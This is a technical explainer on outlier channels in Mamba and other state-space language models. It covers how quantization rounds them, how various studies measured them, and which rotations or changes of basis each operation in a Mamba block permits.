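# Outlier Channels in Mamba and Other State-Space Models: Finding Them, Quantizing Around Them, and What They Show About the Basis

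## Mamba's channels and how quantization rounds them

Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) is a neural-network architecture for sequences, most often text, proposed as an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer compares each token (a word or a piece of one) with every earlier token, so the work of training on a text grows with the square of its length. A Mamba model processes the tokens in order and updates a fixed-size memory at each one. The idea goes back to the state-space models of control theory, which describe a system by a hidden state that changes over time. Researchers also call Mamba and its relatives state-space models (SSMs).

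Quantization makes a model easier to run on a small device by storing its numbers in fewer bits. It converts 16-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit integers, which take less memory and which a GPU can multiply faster. *Quamba2* (Chiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba at 5.3 GB in 16 bits, 2.8 GB in 8 bits and 1.5 GB with 4-bit weights. Methods that quantize transformers well without retraining worked badly on Mamba. *Quamba* (Chiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that plain 8-bit rounding made performance collapse in Mamba models of every size tested. Part of the cause was a set of very large values in the vectors that Mamba's recurrence outputs.

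Those large values tend to appear in the same few coordinates, called outlier channels, across many tokens and inputs. Because of how quantization rounds values, one large coordinate can make thousands of small ones less accurate. The possible fixes depend on how Mamba handles each coordinate.

### Tokens, channels and state slots

The numbers at a given point inside the model form a table with a row for each token and a column for each channel. A channel is one coordinate of the vector that the model holds for each token. An outlier channel is a column with large entries for nearly every token. Transformer researchers use a different term, massive activation, for a single huge entry at one token and one channel.

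The third axis exists only inside Mamba's recurrence. For each channel, the recurrence keeps a short list of running totals as its memory of the tokens so far. Each total is a state slot, and the length of the list is the state dimension. Gu and Dao write the sheet's size as L by D (tokens by channels) and the memory's size as D by N (channels by slots). Papers name these axes inconsistently. Quamba (Chiang et al.), for example, uses "token dimension" for the width of each token's vector, which is the channel axis.

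Most quantization papers test Mamba-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. Gu and Dao based its depth and width on GPT-3, whose version of about this size has 32 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Two Mamba blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer, so Mamba-2.8B has 64 blocks instead of 32. Each block doubles the width internally, which gives 5,120 inner channels. With 16 state slots per channel, one block's memory holds 81,920 numbers, however long the text is.

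### One Mamba block, in order

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, a vector of 2,560 numbers per token. The block starts from $u$, a normalized copy of that vector. In the input projection, two learned matrices widen $u$ into two vectors, $x$ and $z$, of 5,120 numbers each. The block sends $x$ through the recurrence and uses $z$ as a gate.

Next, a depthwise convolution replaces each entry of $x$ with a weighted sum of the same channel's values at the current token and the three tokens before it. "Depthwise" means that each channel is convolved separately, with its own four weights. The block then applies a smooth nonlinear function, $\mathrm{SiLU}(v) = v/(1+e^{-v})$, to each entry separately. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps every negative number to between about −0.28 and 0. The result is the scan input, which is the only quantity called $x$ in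 quantization papers.

The scan itself is a recurrence over tokens. In the notation of the Quamba paper it reads

$$h_t = \dot{A}_t h_{t-1} + \dot{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the memory after token $t$ and $y_t$ is the scan output. The dotted quantities come from $\dot{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $\dot{B}_t \approx \Delta_t B_t$. This compact form hides the structure that matters for outliers, so it helps to write out one channel $c$ and one slot $n$:

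$$h_t[c,n] = e^{\Delta_t[c]\,A[c,n]}\; h_{t-1}[c,n] + \Delta_t[c]\,B_t[n]\,x_t[c],$$

$$y_t[c] = \sum_{n=1}^{16} C_t[n]\,h_t[c,n] + D[c]\,x_t[c].$$

At each token, each slot multiplies its old contents by a decay factor and adds the weighted new input. The channel's output is a weighted sum over its 16 slots, plus an optional term proportional to the input. Channel $c$ of the input affects only channel $c$ of the output.

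The table $A$ holds negative numbers, one per channel and slot, that are learned in training and then fixed. Gu and Dao initialize each channel's 16 entries to −1, −2 and so on down to −16. The other three quantities change with the text, because learned linear maps compute them from $x_t$. $B_t$ sets how strongly to write into each slot, $C_t$ sets how strongly to read from it, and $\Delta_t$, which a softplus function keeps positive, governs the decay. All 5,120 channels share the 16 entries of $B_t$ and the 16 of $C_t$, but each channel has its own $\Delta_t[c]$.

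Gu and Dao set the starting value of $\Delta$ between 0.001 and 0.1. At $\Delta = 0.1$, the first slot keeps $e^{-0.1}$, about 90%, of its contents per token and loses half of them in seven tokens, while the sixteenth slot keeps only 20% per token. At $\Delta = 0.001$, the first slot takes almost 700 tokens to lose half. Because $\Delta$ depends on the input, one token can erase a channel's memory and the next can leave it almost unchanged, which is what "selective" means in "selective scan". In 350-million-parameter models, Gu and Dao measured a perplexity (prediction error, lower is better) of 10.93 with all three quantities fixed, 9.81 when only $\Delta$ depended on the input, and 8.71 when all three did.

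Gu and Dao call $\Delta$ a step size, but it is unrelated to a quantizer's step size. The name comes from older state-space models. Soydan, Bessa and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIDES* that $\Delta$ was the real time between two observations in those models and has become a learned gate in Mamba.

After the scan, the block gates $y$ by multiplying each channel by the matching entry of $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$. The output projection, a third large matrix, maps the 5,120 channels back to 2,560, and the block adds the result to the residual stream. RMSNorm then divides the sum by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each channel by a learned weight. The next block receives this normalized copy, while the residual stream keeps the unnormalized sum.

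Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, list these operations one by one and mark the convolution and the scan as independent along the channels. Extending their marks to the rest of the block gives this:

| Step | Numbers per token | Mixes channels? | Mixes tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input projection | 5,120 for x, 5,120 for z | yes | no |
| Depthwise convolution | 5,120 | no | yes, the last four |
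| SiLU | 5,120 | no | no |
| Maps from x to B, C and Δ | 16, 16 and 5,120 | yes | no |
| Selective scan | 5,120 | no | yes, all earlier ones |
| Gate | 5,120 | no | no |
| Output projection | 2,560 | yes | no |
| Residual addition and RMSNorm | 2,560 | only through one common scale | no |

Between the input and output projections, each channel is processed separately, and other channels affect it only through $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$. The three 2,560 × 5,120 matrices in these projections hold nearly all of the model's weights, about 39 million per block and 2.5 billion over 64 blocks.

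### What Mamba-2 changes

The scan is awkward for a GPU, which is fastest at multiplying large matrices. Dao and Gu redesigned it to fit. They group the inner channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, and give each head a single decay factor per token, the same for every channel in the head and for every slot:

$$h_t[c,n] = a_t[k]\; h_{t-1}[c,n] + B_t[n]\,x_t[c] \qquad \text{for channel } c \text{ in head } k.$$

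Here $\Delta$ is folded into $a$ and $B$ to shorten the notation. With 5,120 inner channels and heads of 64, a Mamba-2 block needs 80 decay factors per token. A Mamba-1 block needs 81,920, computed from 5,120 values of $\Delta$ and the fixed table $A$. Each channel in Mamba-2 still has its own memory, and input channel $c$ still affects only output channel $c$. But the memories of the 64 neighbouring channels in a head now decay at exactly the same rate, which affects which changes of coordinates the scan permits.

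Dao and Gu changed two other things that affect quantization. A Mamba-2 block computes $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ directly from its input $u$, in parallel with $x$, whereas a Mamba-1 block computes them from $x$ after the convolution. Mamba-2 also has an extra normalization between the gate and the output projection, which they added because their larger models had become unstable in training.

The Mamba-2 paper describes the single decay per head as a slight loss of expressive power in return for speed, and reports that a dedicated implementation runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's scan. This speed lets Mamba-2 models use more memory slots per channel, usually 64 or 128. The loss also seems small at larger scale. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same data, both with 56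 blocks, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 128 slots per channel. The Mamba-2 model averaged 57.28 on their benchmarks against 56.71 for Mamba, and the Mamba model was almost three times slower. They trained only one model of each kind, and the two blocks differ in more than the decay, so the result can't isolate the effect of the shared decay.

### Rounding to a grid

Papers on quantization label a scheme by how many bits it uses for weights, which are fixed by training, and for activations, which the model computes as it runs, such as $x$ and $y$. W8A8 means 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit floating-point activations. In the Quamba2 paper, Chiang and colleagues recommend W4A8 for a server that handles many requests at once and W4A16 for a single user with short prompts. The labels omit some exceptions.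 The original Quamba is a W8A8 method, but its scan and output projection still return 16-bit numbers, and the normalization weights and the model's first and last layers stay in 16 bits.

All of these are forms of post-training quantization: the engineer takes a finished model and converts it, with no further training. The usual conversion is symmetric uniform quantization. For a tensor $X$ (any array of numbers) and $N$ bits, it computes

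$$\bar{X} = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\left\lfloor \frac{X}{s} \right\rceil,\; -2^{N-1},\; 2^{N-1}-1\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|X|}{2^{N-1}-1}.$$

The half-brackets mean rounding to the nearest integer, and the clamp replaces anything outside the range with the nearest limit. The step size $s$ is also called the scaling factor. At 8 bits the integers run from −128 to 127 and $s$ is the largest absolute value divided by 127; at 4 bits they run from −8 to 7 and the divisor is 7. Multiplying the integer by $s$ gives back an approximate value, with an error of at most half a step for values inside the range.

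The largest value alone therefore sets the step for all the others. The engineer can look up the maximum for weights, but for activations it depends on the text. In a static scheme, the engineer runs sample text through the model, records the maxima and fixes $s$ in advance. If later text produces a larger value, the clamp reduces it to the recorded maximum.

Using more than one step size reduces this problem. A per-tensor scheme uses one step size $s$ for all tokens and channels, while a per-channel scheme uses a separate $s_c$ for each channel, so an outlier channel gets a coarse grid and its neighbours keep fine ones. The per-channel scheme is much more accurate, but it complicates the matrix multiplication that follows. A projection computes sums of the form $\sum_c W_{jc}\,x_c$. With a single step size, $x_c \approx s\,q_c$ with $q_c$ an integer, and the sum becomes $s \sum_c W_{jc}\,q_c$,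 so the chip can do the whole sum in integers and multiply by $s$ once at the end. With a step size for each channel, the sum is $\sum_c W_{jc}\,s_c\,q_c$, and the $s_c$ cannot be factored out. The engineer can multiply column $c$ of the weights by $s_c$ beforehand, but an outlier channel's large $s_c$ then makes its column large, which makes the weights harder to round accurately.

Quamba2 (Chiang et al.) compromises between one step size for the whole tensor and one for each channel. It sorts the channels of the scan input by size and clusters them into four groups of heads with four groups of channels in each, which gives 16 step sizes for the tensor.

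### One large channel among 1,024

Suppose a vector has 1,024 channels, one holding the value 100 and the other 1,023 holding values between 0.3 and 1.1. An 8-bit per-tensor quantizer sets the step at 100/127 ≈ 0.79. It stores the large channel exactly, as 127 steps. A channel at 1.0 is 1.27 steps, which rounds to one step and becomes 0.79 when converted back. Channels at 0.5 and 1.1 also round to one step, while a channel at 0.3 rounds to zero. After quantization, the 1,023 ordinary channels take only two values, 0 and 0.79.

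Remove the large channel and the same formula gives a step of 1.1/127, or 0.0087, about ninety times finer.

If all the ordinary values are exactly 1, the error vector has length 6.8. That is about 6% of the original vector's length of 105, but nearly all of that length comes from the one large channel. Relative to the ordinary channels alone, the error is 21%. Whether this hurts the model depends on how much the next matrix relies on those 1,023 channels.

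At 4 bits the step is 100/7 = 14.3, everything below 7.1 rounds to zero, and the ordinary channels disappear altogether.

Clipping can partly solve this. If the engineer sets the step size from the ordinary values and clips anything larger, the 1,023 ordinary channels keep their detail, and the large one drops from 100 to about 1.1. Losing the large value does no harm if it was a fluke, but the loss is ruinous if the model depends on it. An outlier channel doesn't look like a fluke, because it is large across many tokens and inputs.

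### Rotations and privileged bases

A rotation is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix $R$, one for which $R^\top R$ is the identity. It changes the coordinates of vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. (Strictly, orthogonal matrices include reflections, but quantization papers call them all rotations.) Suppose there are two channels and each token is a point, with channel 1 on the horizontal axis and channel 2 on the vertical. If channel 1 is an outlier, the points form a long thin cloud along the horizontal axis. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the cloud on the diagonal, so both coordinates are large and neither stands out. For example, the vector (100, 1) becomes (101/√2, 99/√2), or about (71.4, 70.0). The smaller maximum reduces the 8-bit step from 0.79 to 0.56. This gain is small with two channels, but it grows when a rotation can spread one large value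 over many. Multiplying by $R^\top$ recovers (100, 1) exactly. When the next operation is a matrix multiplication, the engineer can build $R^\top$ into that matrix ahead of time, and the model's output does not change apart from rounding.

Other operations do depend on the choice of coordinate axes, or basis. A basis is called privileged when the architecture or the training treats its axes differently from other directions in the same space. SiLU privileges a basis because it acts on each coordinate separately. Applied to the two-channel vector (2, −2), it gives (1.76, −0.24). Rotating the vector first gives (0, 2.83), SiLU turns that into (0, 2.67), and rotating back gives (1.89, −1.89), which is a different result. A matrix with freely learned entries does not favour any axes in this way, but training can privilege a basis even where the architecture doesn't. Gu and Dao trained their models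 with AdamW, an optimizer that scales the update to each weight by that weight's own history of gradients, and so works entry by entry. Rounding also works entry by entry, which is why a rotation can help it. In the drawing, an outlier channel is a cloud whose long direction lies along an axis. If nothing in the model or its training favoured the axes, that long direction could point anywhere, and in a space of 5,120 dimensions it would almost never line up with a single channel by chance.

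## Measuring outlier channels in a Mamba model

How many outlier channels a model has depends on which tensor the researcher measures, on what text, and against what threshold. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a tensor. In a Mamba-1 block the candidates include the vector that enters the input projection, the scan input, the scan's memory, the scan output, and the vector that enters the output projection. Weight matrices qualify too, and they need no text.
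2. Run calibration text through the unquantized model and record the tensor at every token. For the Quamba paper, Chiang and colleagues used 512 random sentences from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.
3. For each channel $c$, keep the largest absolute value over all tokens, $M_c = \max_t |v_t[c]|$, and a measure of spread such as the variance.
4. Flag the channels whose $M_c$ lies above a threshold.
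5. Run different text and check whether the same channels come out large again, token after token.

Step 5 is needed because $M_c$ depends on only one token per channel. A channel that stays at 100 throughout and one that reaches 100 only once in ten thousand tokens have the same $M_c$.

The choice of text also matters, because maxima measured on one set of texts are poor estimates for other texts, even when the calibration set has hundreds of sentences. Chiang and colleagues quantized Mamba-2.8B to 8 bits with step sizes fixed from the calibration maxima, and average accuracy on six tasks fell from 63.1% to 45.9%. When they recomputed the step sizes for each new input, it fell only to 59.4%.

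### What the statistics detect and miss

Identifying an outlier channel requires comparing values across tokens. Suppose a layer has 1,024 channels, and at every token one channel has a value of 100 and the other 1,023 have a value of 1. If the 100 is always in channel 7, then channel 7 is an outlier channel. If the 100 moves to a new channel at each token, cycling through all 1,024, there is no outlier channel, even though any single token looks much the same as before.

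The most common threshold is six standard deviations from the mean. About two in a billion values from a normal distribution lie that far out. In both cases the 100 is 32 standard deviations above the mean of all entries, so the rule flags one channel in case A and all 1,024 in case B, where every channel holds a 100 at some point. If the engineer instead takes the mean and standard deviation over the 1,024 channel maxima, the rule flags no channels in case B, because the maxima are identical.

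The rule can also miss outliers when there are too many of them. Suppose $k$ of $d$ channels hold the same large value at every token and the rest are near zero. The large channels lie $\sqrt{(d-k)/k}$ standard deviations above the mean, however large the value is. With 1,536 channels, 15 outliers (1%) lie ten standard deviations above, but 42 outliers lie just under six, so the rule flags none of them.

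Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Taken over the whole tensor, both cases above have a kurtosis of 1,022, so this statistic can't tell a fixed outlier channel from a wandering outlier. It can't tell how large the outlier is either, because replacing the 100s with 10,000s leaves the 1,022 unchanged. It does show how far a few values dominate. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) gives the figures for a 12-layer transformer: between the embeddings and layer 11, the average variance roughly doubled, from 0.25 to 0.58, while the kurtosis rose from 9 to 271.

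Kurtosis over the tokens of a single channel detects massive activations but misses steady outlier channels. It is high for a channel with one spike and close to 3 for a channel whose values stay around 100 with roughly Gaussian noise.

The direct test for a steady channel is persistence, the share of tokens at which the channel is among the $k$ largest, compared with the $k/d$ expected by chance. Channel 7 has a persistence of 100% in case A, while every channel in case B has about 0.1%. *OSC* (2026) marked every token-channel pair whose activation exceeded a threshold in the transformer Qwen3-8B and found the same channels large at all tokens. It set a separate threshold for each layer because activations grow with depth, so a single threshold would mostly select the late layers.

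A persistence count ignores size, so a channel that is always slightly larger than the rest scores as well as one a hundred times larger. It also misses rare spikes that set the step size in static quantization. Spikes can also distort the maxima. To prevent this, *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the massive activations from its transformers' inputs before looking for outlier channels.

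### Mamba-PTQ, the first study

In *Mamba-PTQ* (July 2024), Pierro and Abreu applied the six-deviation rule to Mamba. They took the rule from a 2021 transformer study by Bondarenko and colleagues. They ran part of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, through Mamba-130m and plotted each channel's absolute maximum at four linear layers: the input, output, x and time-step projections. The x projection computes $B$, $C$ and a short vector from the scan input, and the time-step projection turns that vector into $\Delta$.

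Outliers made up less than 1% of channels at the input, x and output projections. At the x and output projections, that is at most 15 of the model's 1,536 inner channels. The outlier channels at the input projection were mostly the same from layer to layer, while those at the x and output projections followed no regular pattern. The time-step projection had almost no outlier channels. Pierro and Abreu report similar results for the other model sizes.

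The consistency at the input projection fits the architecture, because every layer's input projection receives a normalized copy of the same residual stream. Inner channels are not shared between layers, so channel 12 of one block has no connection to channel 12 of the next.

The result for the time-step projection is limited evidence because its input in Mamba-130m has only 48 entries. By the formula above, one steady outlier among 48 lies 6.9 standard deviations from the mean, but two each lie only 4.8 away, so the rule could miss a pair of large channels.

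To test whether the model depends on the outliers, Pierro and Abreu set them to zero and measured accuracy on six tasks. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and the other five tasks are multiple choice.

| Model | Outliers set to zero at | LAMBADA | Average of six tasks | Drop in average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130m | nowhere | 44.25% | 52.64% | |
| | input projection | 0% | 39.37% | 13.27 |
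| | x projection | 26.88% | 46.71% | 5.93 |
| | time-step projection | 44.25% | 51.91% | 0.73 |
| | output projection | 32.45% | 50.83% | 1.81 |
| | all four | 0% | 40.03% | 12.61 |
| Mamba-2.8b | nowhere | 69.24% | 68.46% | |
| | all four | 7.45% | 50.97% | 17.49 |

The paper gives the overall drops as 12.61% and 17.49%, but these are percentage points. The 12.61-point drop understates the damage to the small model. Its average fell to 40.03%, and guessing on the multiple-choice tasks while scoring zero on LAMBADA would average 37.5%, so it had lost nearly all its ability on these tasks. Almost all of this drop comes from zeroing the outliers at the input projection, where they belong to the residual stream. Zeroing them at all four sites lowered the average slightly less than zeroing them at the input projection alone, which suggests that differences of about half a point are noise.

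The HellaSwag scores may not be comparable with their baselines. Zeroing the time-step outliers did not change accuracy on LAMBADA, PIQA, RTE or COPA, but HellaSwag accuracy fell from 35.25% to 30.80%. Pierro and Abreu may have used length-normalized accuracy for the HellaSwag baselines but not for the altered models, since their baselines match the length-normalized figures in the Quamba paper. The main result holds either way, because zeroing all four sites still lowers accuracy by 13.2 points in the small model and 17.6 in the large one when HellaSwag is excluded.

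Pierro and Abreu did not zero an equal number of randomly chosen channels for comparison, so their experiment can't show how much of the loss is specific to the outliers and how much would follow from deleting any 1% of channels. Deleting random channels would almost certainly do less harm, because they hold much less of the vector's squared length. In case A above, zeroing channel 7 removes 91% of it, while zeroing a random channel removes about 0.01%. A stricter comparison would delete enough ordinary channels to remove the same squared length. Another would replace each outlier with its average over tokens, which would show whether the model uses the channel's changes or only its constant level.

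Their quantization results for Mamba-1.4b, each with one step size per tensor, were:

| Task | 16-bit | W8 (mlp) | W8 (all) | W4 (mlp) | W4 (all) | W8A8 (mlp) | W8A8 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 64.95% | 64.43% | 63.01% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 63.11% | 55.35% |
| HellaSwag | 59.11% | 44.91% | 44.71% | 25.70% | 25.72% | 44.42% | 43.84% |
| PIQA | 74.16% | 74.32% | 73.07% | 52.29% | 52.39% | 73.01% | 70.24% |
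| WinoGrande | 61.4% | 60.06% | 60.06% | 51.54% | 50.99% | 60.06% | 54.3% |
| RTE | 48.01% | 48.01% | 51.62% | 52.35% | 55.23% | 51.62% | 52.71% |
| COPA | 79% | 77% | 76% | 56% | 64% | 76% | 75% |

The "mlp" columns seem to cover only the large projections, and the "all" columns seem to cover the remaining layers too. W8 and W4 leave the activations in 16 bits.

Pierro and Abreu conclude that activation outliers make Mamba hard to quantize. The table only partly supports this. Rounding the activations in all layers reduced LAMBADA accuracy from 63.01% to 55.35%, but rounding only the weights to 4 bits reduced it to zero. With 8-bit weights alone, Mamba-790m fell from 61.71% to 2.64%, while the 370m and 1.4b models lost less than a percentage point. A few extreme weights in the 790m model could explain its drop, and later work found outliers in Mamba's weights.

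Pierro and Abreu also kept the scan output in 16 bits when they rounded the outputs of the linear layers, so their W8A8 results don't show the effect of rounding the tensor that the Quamba paper identified as having the largest values.

### The sites that later work named

Quamba (Chiang et al.) includes box plots of the scan input and scan output in every layer of four Mamba models, from 130m to 2.8b parameters. The scan input stayed below 10. Its distribution was skewed, and at most 0.1% of its values were outliers. The scan output reached 100 or more, and its outliers grew towards the end of the model. Each box plot pools all tokens and channels, so the plots show how large the extreme values are but not which tokens or channels they occur in.

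Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *MambaQuant*, plotted the maximum and variance of each channel and found differences between channels at three sites. In language models, they found outliers in the weights of the gate projection, the half of the input projection that produces $z$. In Vim, a Mamba model for images, the output projection's input varied most from channel to channel. The third site was the output of the scan operator, where they attribute the differences to the scan's repeated multiplication by the same parameters. Their "scan output" is the memory $h$ just before the multiplication by $C$, while the one Chiang and colleagues measured in the Quamba paper is $y$, which comes after it.

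Gate-projection weights would help explain why 4-bit weights alone broke the model in Pierro and Abreu's tests. They may also bear on Mamba-790m's unusually large accuracy loss in Xu and colleagues' tests with plain 8-bit rounding. It lost 9.9 points of average accuracy, about twice as much as the 370m, 1.4b and 2.8b models.

Quamba2 uses channel persistence as a design principle. Chiang and colleagues sorted the channels of the scan input in the last block of Mamba2-8B by their calibration maxima, then ran a new text through the model. The new activations kept the sorted order, and so did the scan output. The output order matches the input order partly because Mamba-2 gives each head a single decay, so if one channel's input is steadily twice as large as another's in the same head, its output is also about twice as large.

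The same paper reports persistence along the state-slot axis. $B$ and $C$ in this model consist of eight groups of 128 numbers, and the same few groups held the large values across tokens and inputs. Group six of $B$ was active most of the time, and group seven of both $B$ and $C$ barely varied.

*PTQ4VM* (2024) reports that every vision Mamba backbone tested also has activation outliers in a few specific channels, regardless of the input.

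Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LightMamba*, found the opposite in Mamba2-2.7B. At the input of the output projection, the outliers appeared in different channels for different tokens, as in case B. As evidence, they reported the total error from 4-bit rounding, which was 19.5 with plain rounding. SmoothQuant, which divides each channel by its own fixed factor, gave 18.8, and the related Outlier Suppression+ gave 309.8. Fixed factors help when the outliers stay in the same channels, but here they either barely reduced the error or greatly increased it. A rotation, which doesn't depend on where the outliers are, reduced the error to 13.1.

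### Mamba-2 and hybrid models in 2026

Two 2026 measurements of larger models do not fit the pattern of a few large channels. *SSDi8* (2026) plots the tensors of Mamba-2 8B in its first, middle and last blocks. $B$ and $C$ differed from group to group, as in the Quamba2 paper. *SSDi8* also examines a scaled copy of the scan input that Mamba-2's fast algorithm creates when it processes tokens in chunks. In the last block, the values of this copy grew exponentially with a token's position in the chunk, so a table of its channel maxima would mostly record values from the last positions of each chunk.

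Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 models are hybrids that alternate Mamba blocks with attention. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) examines the input to the Mamba output projection to decide whether that layer could run with 4-bit activations. The 4-bit floating-point format used gives each group of 16 values its own scale and rounds anything below 1/24 of the group's largest value to zero. Almost all of the values were nonzero before rounding, but 27.6% fell below that limit, so Nvidia did not use 4-bit activations for the layer. The paper attributes this to the SiLU gate, which outputs many values close to zero but never exactly zero. By its account, the spread comes as much from very small values as from very large ones. The statistic is computed within each group, so it doesn't show whether particular channels persist as outliers.

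The evidence on outlier channels in Jamba, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, is only indirect. Chiang and colleagues applied LLM.int8, a transformer method that keeps outlier channels in high precision, to its attention and feed-forward layers, and LAMBADA accuracy went from 74.0% to 73.9%. When they extended the method to the Mamba blocks, the model failed outright. Protecting outlier channels in the matrix multiplications was evidently not enough there.

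### Why the measurements disagree

| Tensor | Model | Statistic | Axis and result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input projection, input | Mamba-130m | maximum against six deviations | channels: under 1%, mostly the same in every layer | Pierro and Abreu |
| Gate projection, weights | Mamba language models | maximum and variance | channels: a few large | Xu and colleagues |
| Scan input $x$ | Mamba-130m | maximum against six deviations | channels: under 1%, different in each layer | Pierro and Abreu |
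| Scan input $x$ | Mamba, 130m to 2.8b | box plots | single values: below 10, at most 0.1% outliers | Chiang and colleagues, Quamba |
| Scan input and output | Mamba2-8B, last block | order of calibration maxima | channels: same order across tokens and texts | Chiang and colleagues, Quamba2 |
| Scaled scan input | Mamba-2 8B, last block | distribution by position | tokens: exponential growth within a chunk | *SSDi8* |
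| $B$ and $C$ | Mamba2-8B, last block | distribution by group | state groups: a few large, the same across texts | Chiang and colleagues, Quamba2 |
| Memory $h$ | Mamba models | maximum and variance | channels: uneven | Xu and colleagues |
| Scan output $y$ | Mamba, 130m to 2.8b | box plots | single values: 100 or more, larger in later layers | Chiang and colleagues, Quamba |
| Output projection, input | Mamba-130m | maximum against six deviations | channels: under 1%, different in each layer | Pierro and Abreu |
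| Output projection, input | Vim (images) | variance | channels: uneven | Xu and colleagues |
| Output projection, input | Mamba2-2.7B | activation plot, 4-bit error | channels: different at each token | Wei and colleagues |
| Output projection, input | Nemotron 3.5 (hybrid) | share below 1/24 of block maximum | blocks of 16 values: 27.6% | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |

Several of the apparent conflicts between studies come from measuring different tensors or counting different units. The scan input has outliers in Pierro and Abreu's study and "numerically small" values in the Quamba paper. Both can be true because a channel's values can be much larger than those of its neighbours and still never exceed 10. The percentages are also compatible, since one steady outlier channel among the 1,536 in Mamba-130m makes up 0.07% of the values.

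The findings on persistence may also conflict because the papers measure different tensors. Quamba2 measures the scan output $y$, before the gate, while Wei and colleagues measure the input to the output projection, after the gate. The gate multiplies channel $c$ by $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_t[c])$, which changes from token to token. Suppose one channel of $y$ stays at 100 and another at 5. If the gate is 0.01 for the first and 4 for the second, the results are 1 and 20, so the outlier has moved to the second channel. At the next token the gate may restore the original order. Outliers that stay in one channel of $y$ can therefore look scattered across channels after the gate.

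The choice of tensor can't fully explain the disagreement. Pierro and Abreu measured the same tensor as Wei and colleagues and found distinct outliers in under 1% of channels. If outliers had appeared in every channel of Mamba-130m, the six-deviation rule would have flagged nearly all channels or none. Two other differences could contribute: the models differ in size by a factor of about 20, and Mamba-2 normalizes the gated vector before the output projection, while Mamba-1 does not. Plotting the scan output and the gated vector side by side, token by token, in one Mamba-1 block and one Mamba-2 block would separate the effect of the gate from that of the architecture.

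## Working out which changes of basis a Mamba block allows

An engineer who rotates a vector to spread out an outlier has to cancel the rotation later, or the model's output changes. A weight matrix that comes next can absorb $R^\top$ at no running cost. If some other operation $f$ comes first, the rotation has to pass through it intact:

$$f(Rv) = R\,f(v) \quad \text{for every } v.$$

An operation allows a rotation if this equation holds, either as is or after a one-time change to the operation's learned parameters that keeps their shape. A Mamba block is a chain of operations, so a rotation carried through the whole block must satisfy the equation at every step.

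### Projections, the residual stream and RMSNorm

If a projection with weights $W$ receives the rotated input $Rv$, replacing $W$ with $WR^\top$ keeps its output the same, because $WR^\top R v = Wv$. Replacing $W$ with $RW$ rotates the output instead. Projections therefore allow any rotation of their input or output, but quantization then rounds the rotated weights to 4 or 8 bits.

The residual stream also allows any rotation $R$, because $Ra + Rb = R(a+b)$. But vectors must be in the same coordinates to be added, and all 64 blocks of Mamba-2.8B add to the same stream. The whole model, from the embedding table to the final output layer, must therefore use the same 2,560 × 2,560 rotation. Giving each block its own rotation would require converting the stream at every block boundary, which takes up to 6.6 million multiplications per token each time.

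RMSNorm's division by the root mean square allows any rotation, because a rotation preserves length. For example, (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, and so does (4.95, 0.71), the same vector turned clockwise by 45 degrees. The learned scales that follow do block the rotation, because they stretch some axes more than others. The fix is to move the scales into the next weight. If $g$ is the vector of scales, the engineer replaces the input projection $W$ with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$, removes the scales from the norm, and then applies the rotation, which gives $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,R^\top$. (LayerNorm, which many transformers use, also subtracts the mean of the entries. Only rotations that keep the all-ones direction in place survive that.)

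As in a transformer, an engineer can rotate the outliers in the residual stream without adding computation at inference. Removing these outliers did the most harm in Pierro and Abreu's test. The very large values in the scan output, however, are deeper in the block, among operations that act on each channel separately.

### The depthwise convolution, SiLU and the gate

The depthwise convolution multiplies the current token's vector and the three before it by four diagonal matrices and adds the results. A rotation would have to commute with all four matrices, so it can mix two channels only if they have the same four weights. The 5,120 channels have separately learned weights, and nothing in training makes them coincide. Flipping a channel's sign is harmless, and so is reordering the channels if the weights are reordered to match.

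SiLU is stricter. Suppose that multiplying its input by an invertible matrix $R$ has the same effect as multiplying its output by some matrix $S$. Near zero, $\mathrm{SiLU}(v) \approx v/2 + v^2/4$. Matching the first-order terms gives $S = R$, and matching the second-order terms gives, for each row $i$,

$$\Big(\sum_j R_{ij}v_j\Big)^2 = \sum_j R_{ij}\,v_j^2.$$

The left side contains products of different channels, $v_j v_k$, and the right side contains none. Each row of $R$ can therefore have only one nonzero entry, and that entry must equal its own square, so it is 1. This means $R$ can only relabel the channels. SiLU rules out sign flips because SiLU(2) is 1.76 while SiLU(−2) is −0.24, not −1.76. It also rules out rescaling, since doubling an input of 1 raises the output from 0.73 to 1.76, more than double.

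For the gate, suppose the scan outputs $y = (100, 1)$ and the gate values are 0.01 and 4. The correct result is (1, 4). Rotating $y$ clockwise by 45 degrees first gives (71.4, −70.0), the gate turns that into (0.7, −280), and rotating back gives (198.5, −197.5). The result is wrong because the rotation moves part of the outlier into the second channel, where the gate multiplies it by 4 instead of 0.01.

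Because the gate values change with every token, a rotation of $y$ would have to commute with many different diagonal matrices, so that rotating before or after the gate gives the same result. Only sign flips meet this condition. The gate also allows rescaling each channel of $y$, which carries through to the output projection, and reordering the channels if $y$ and $z$ are reordered in the same way.

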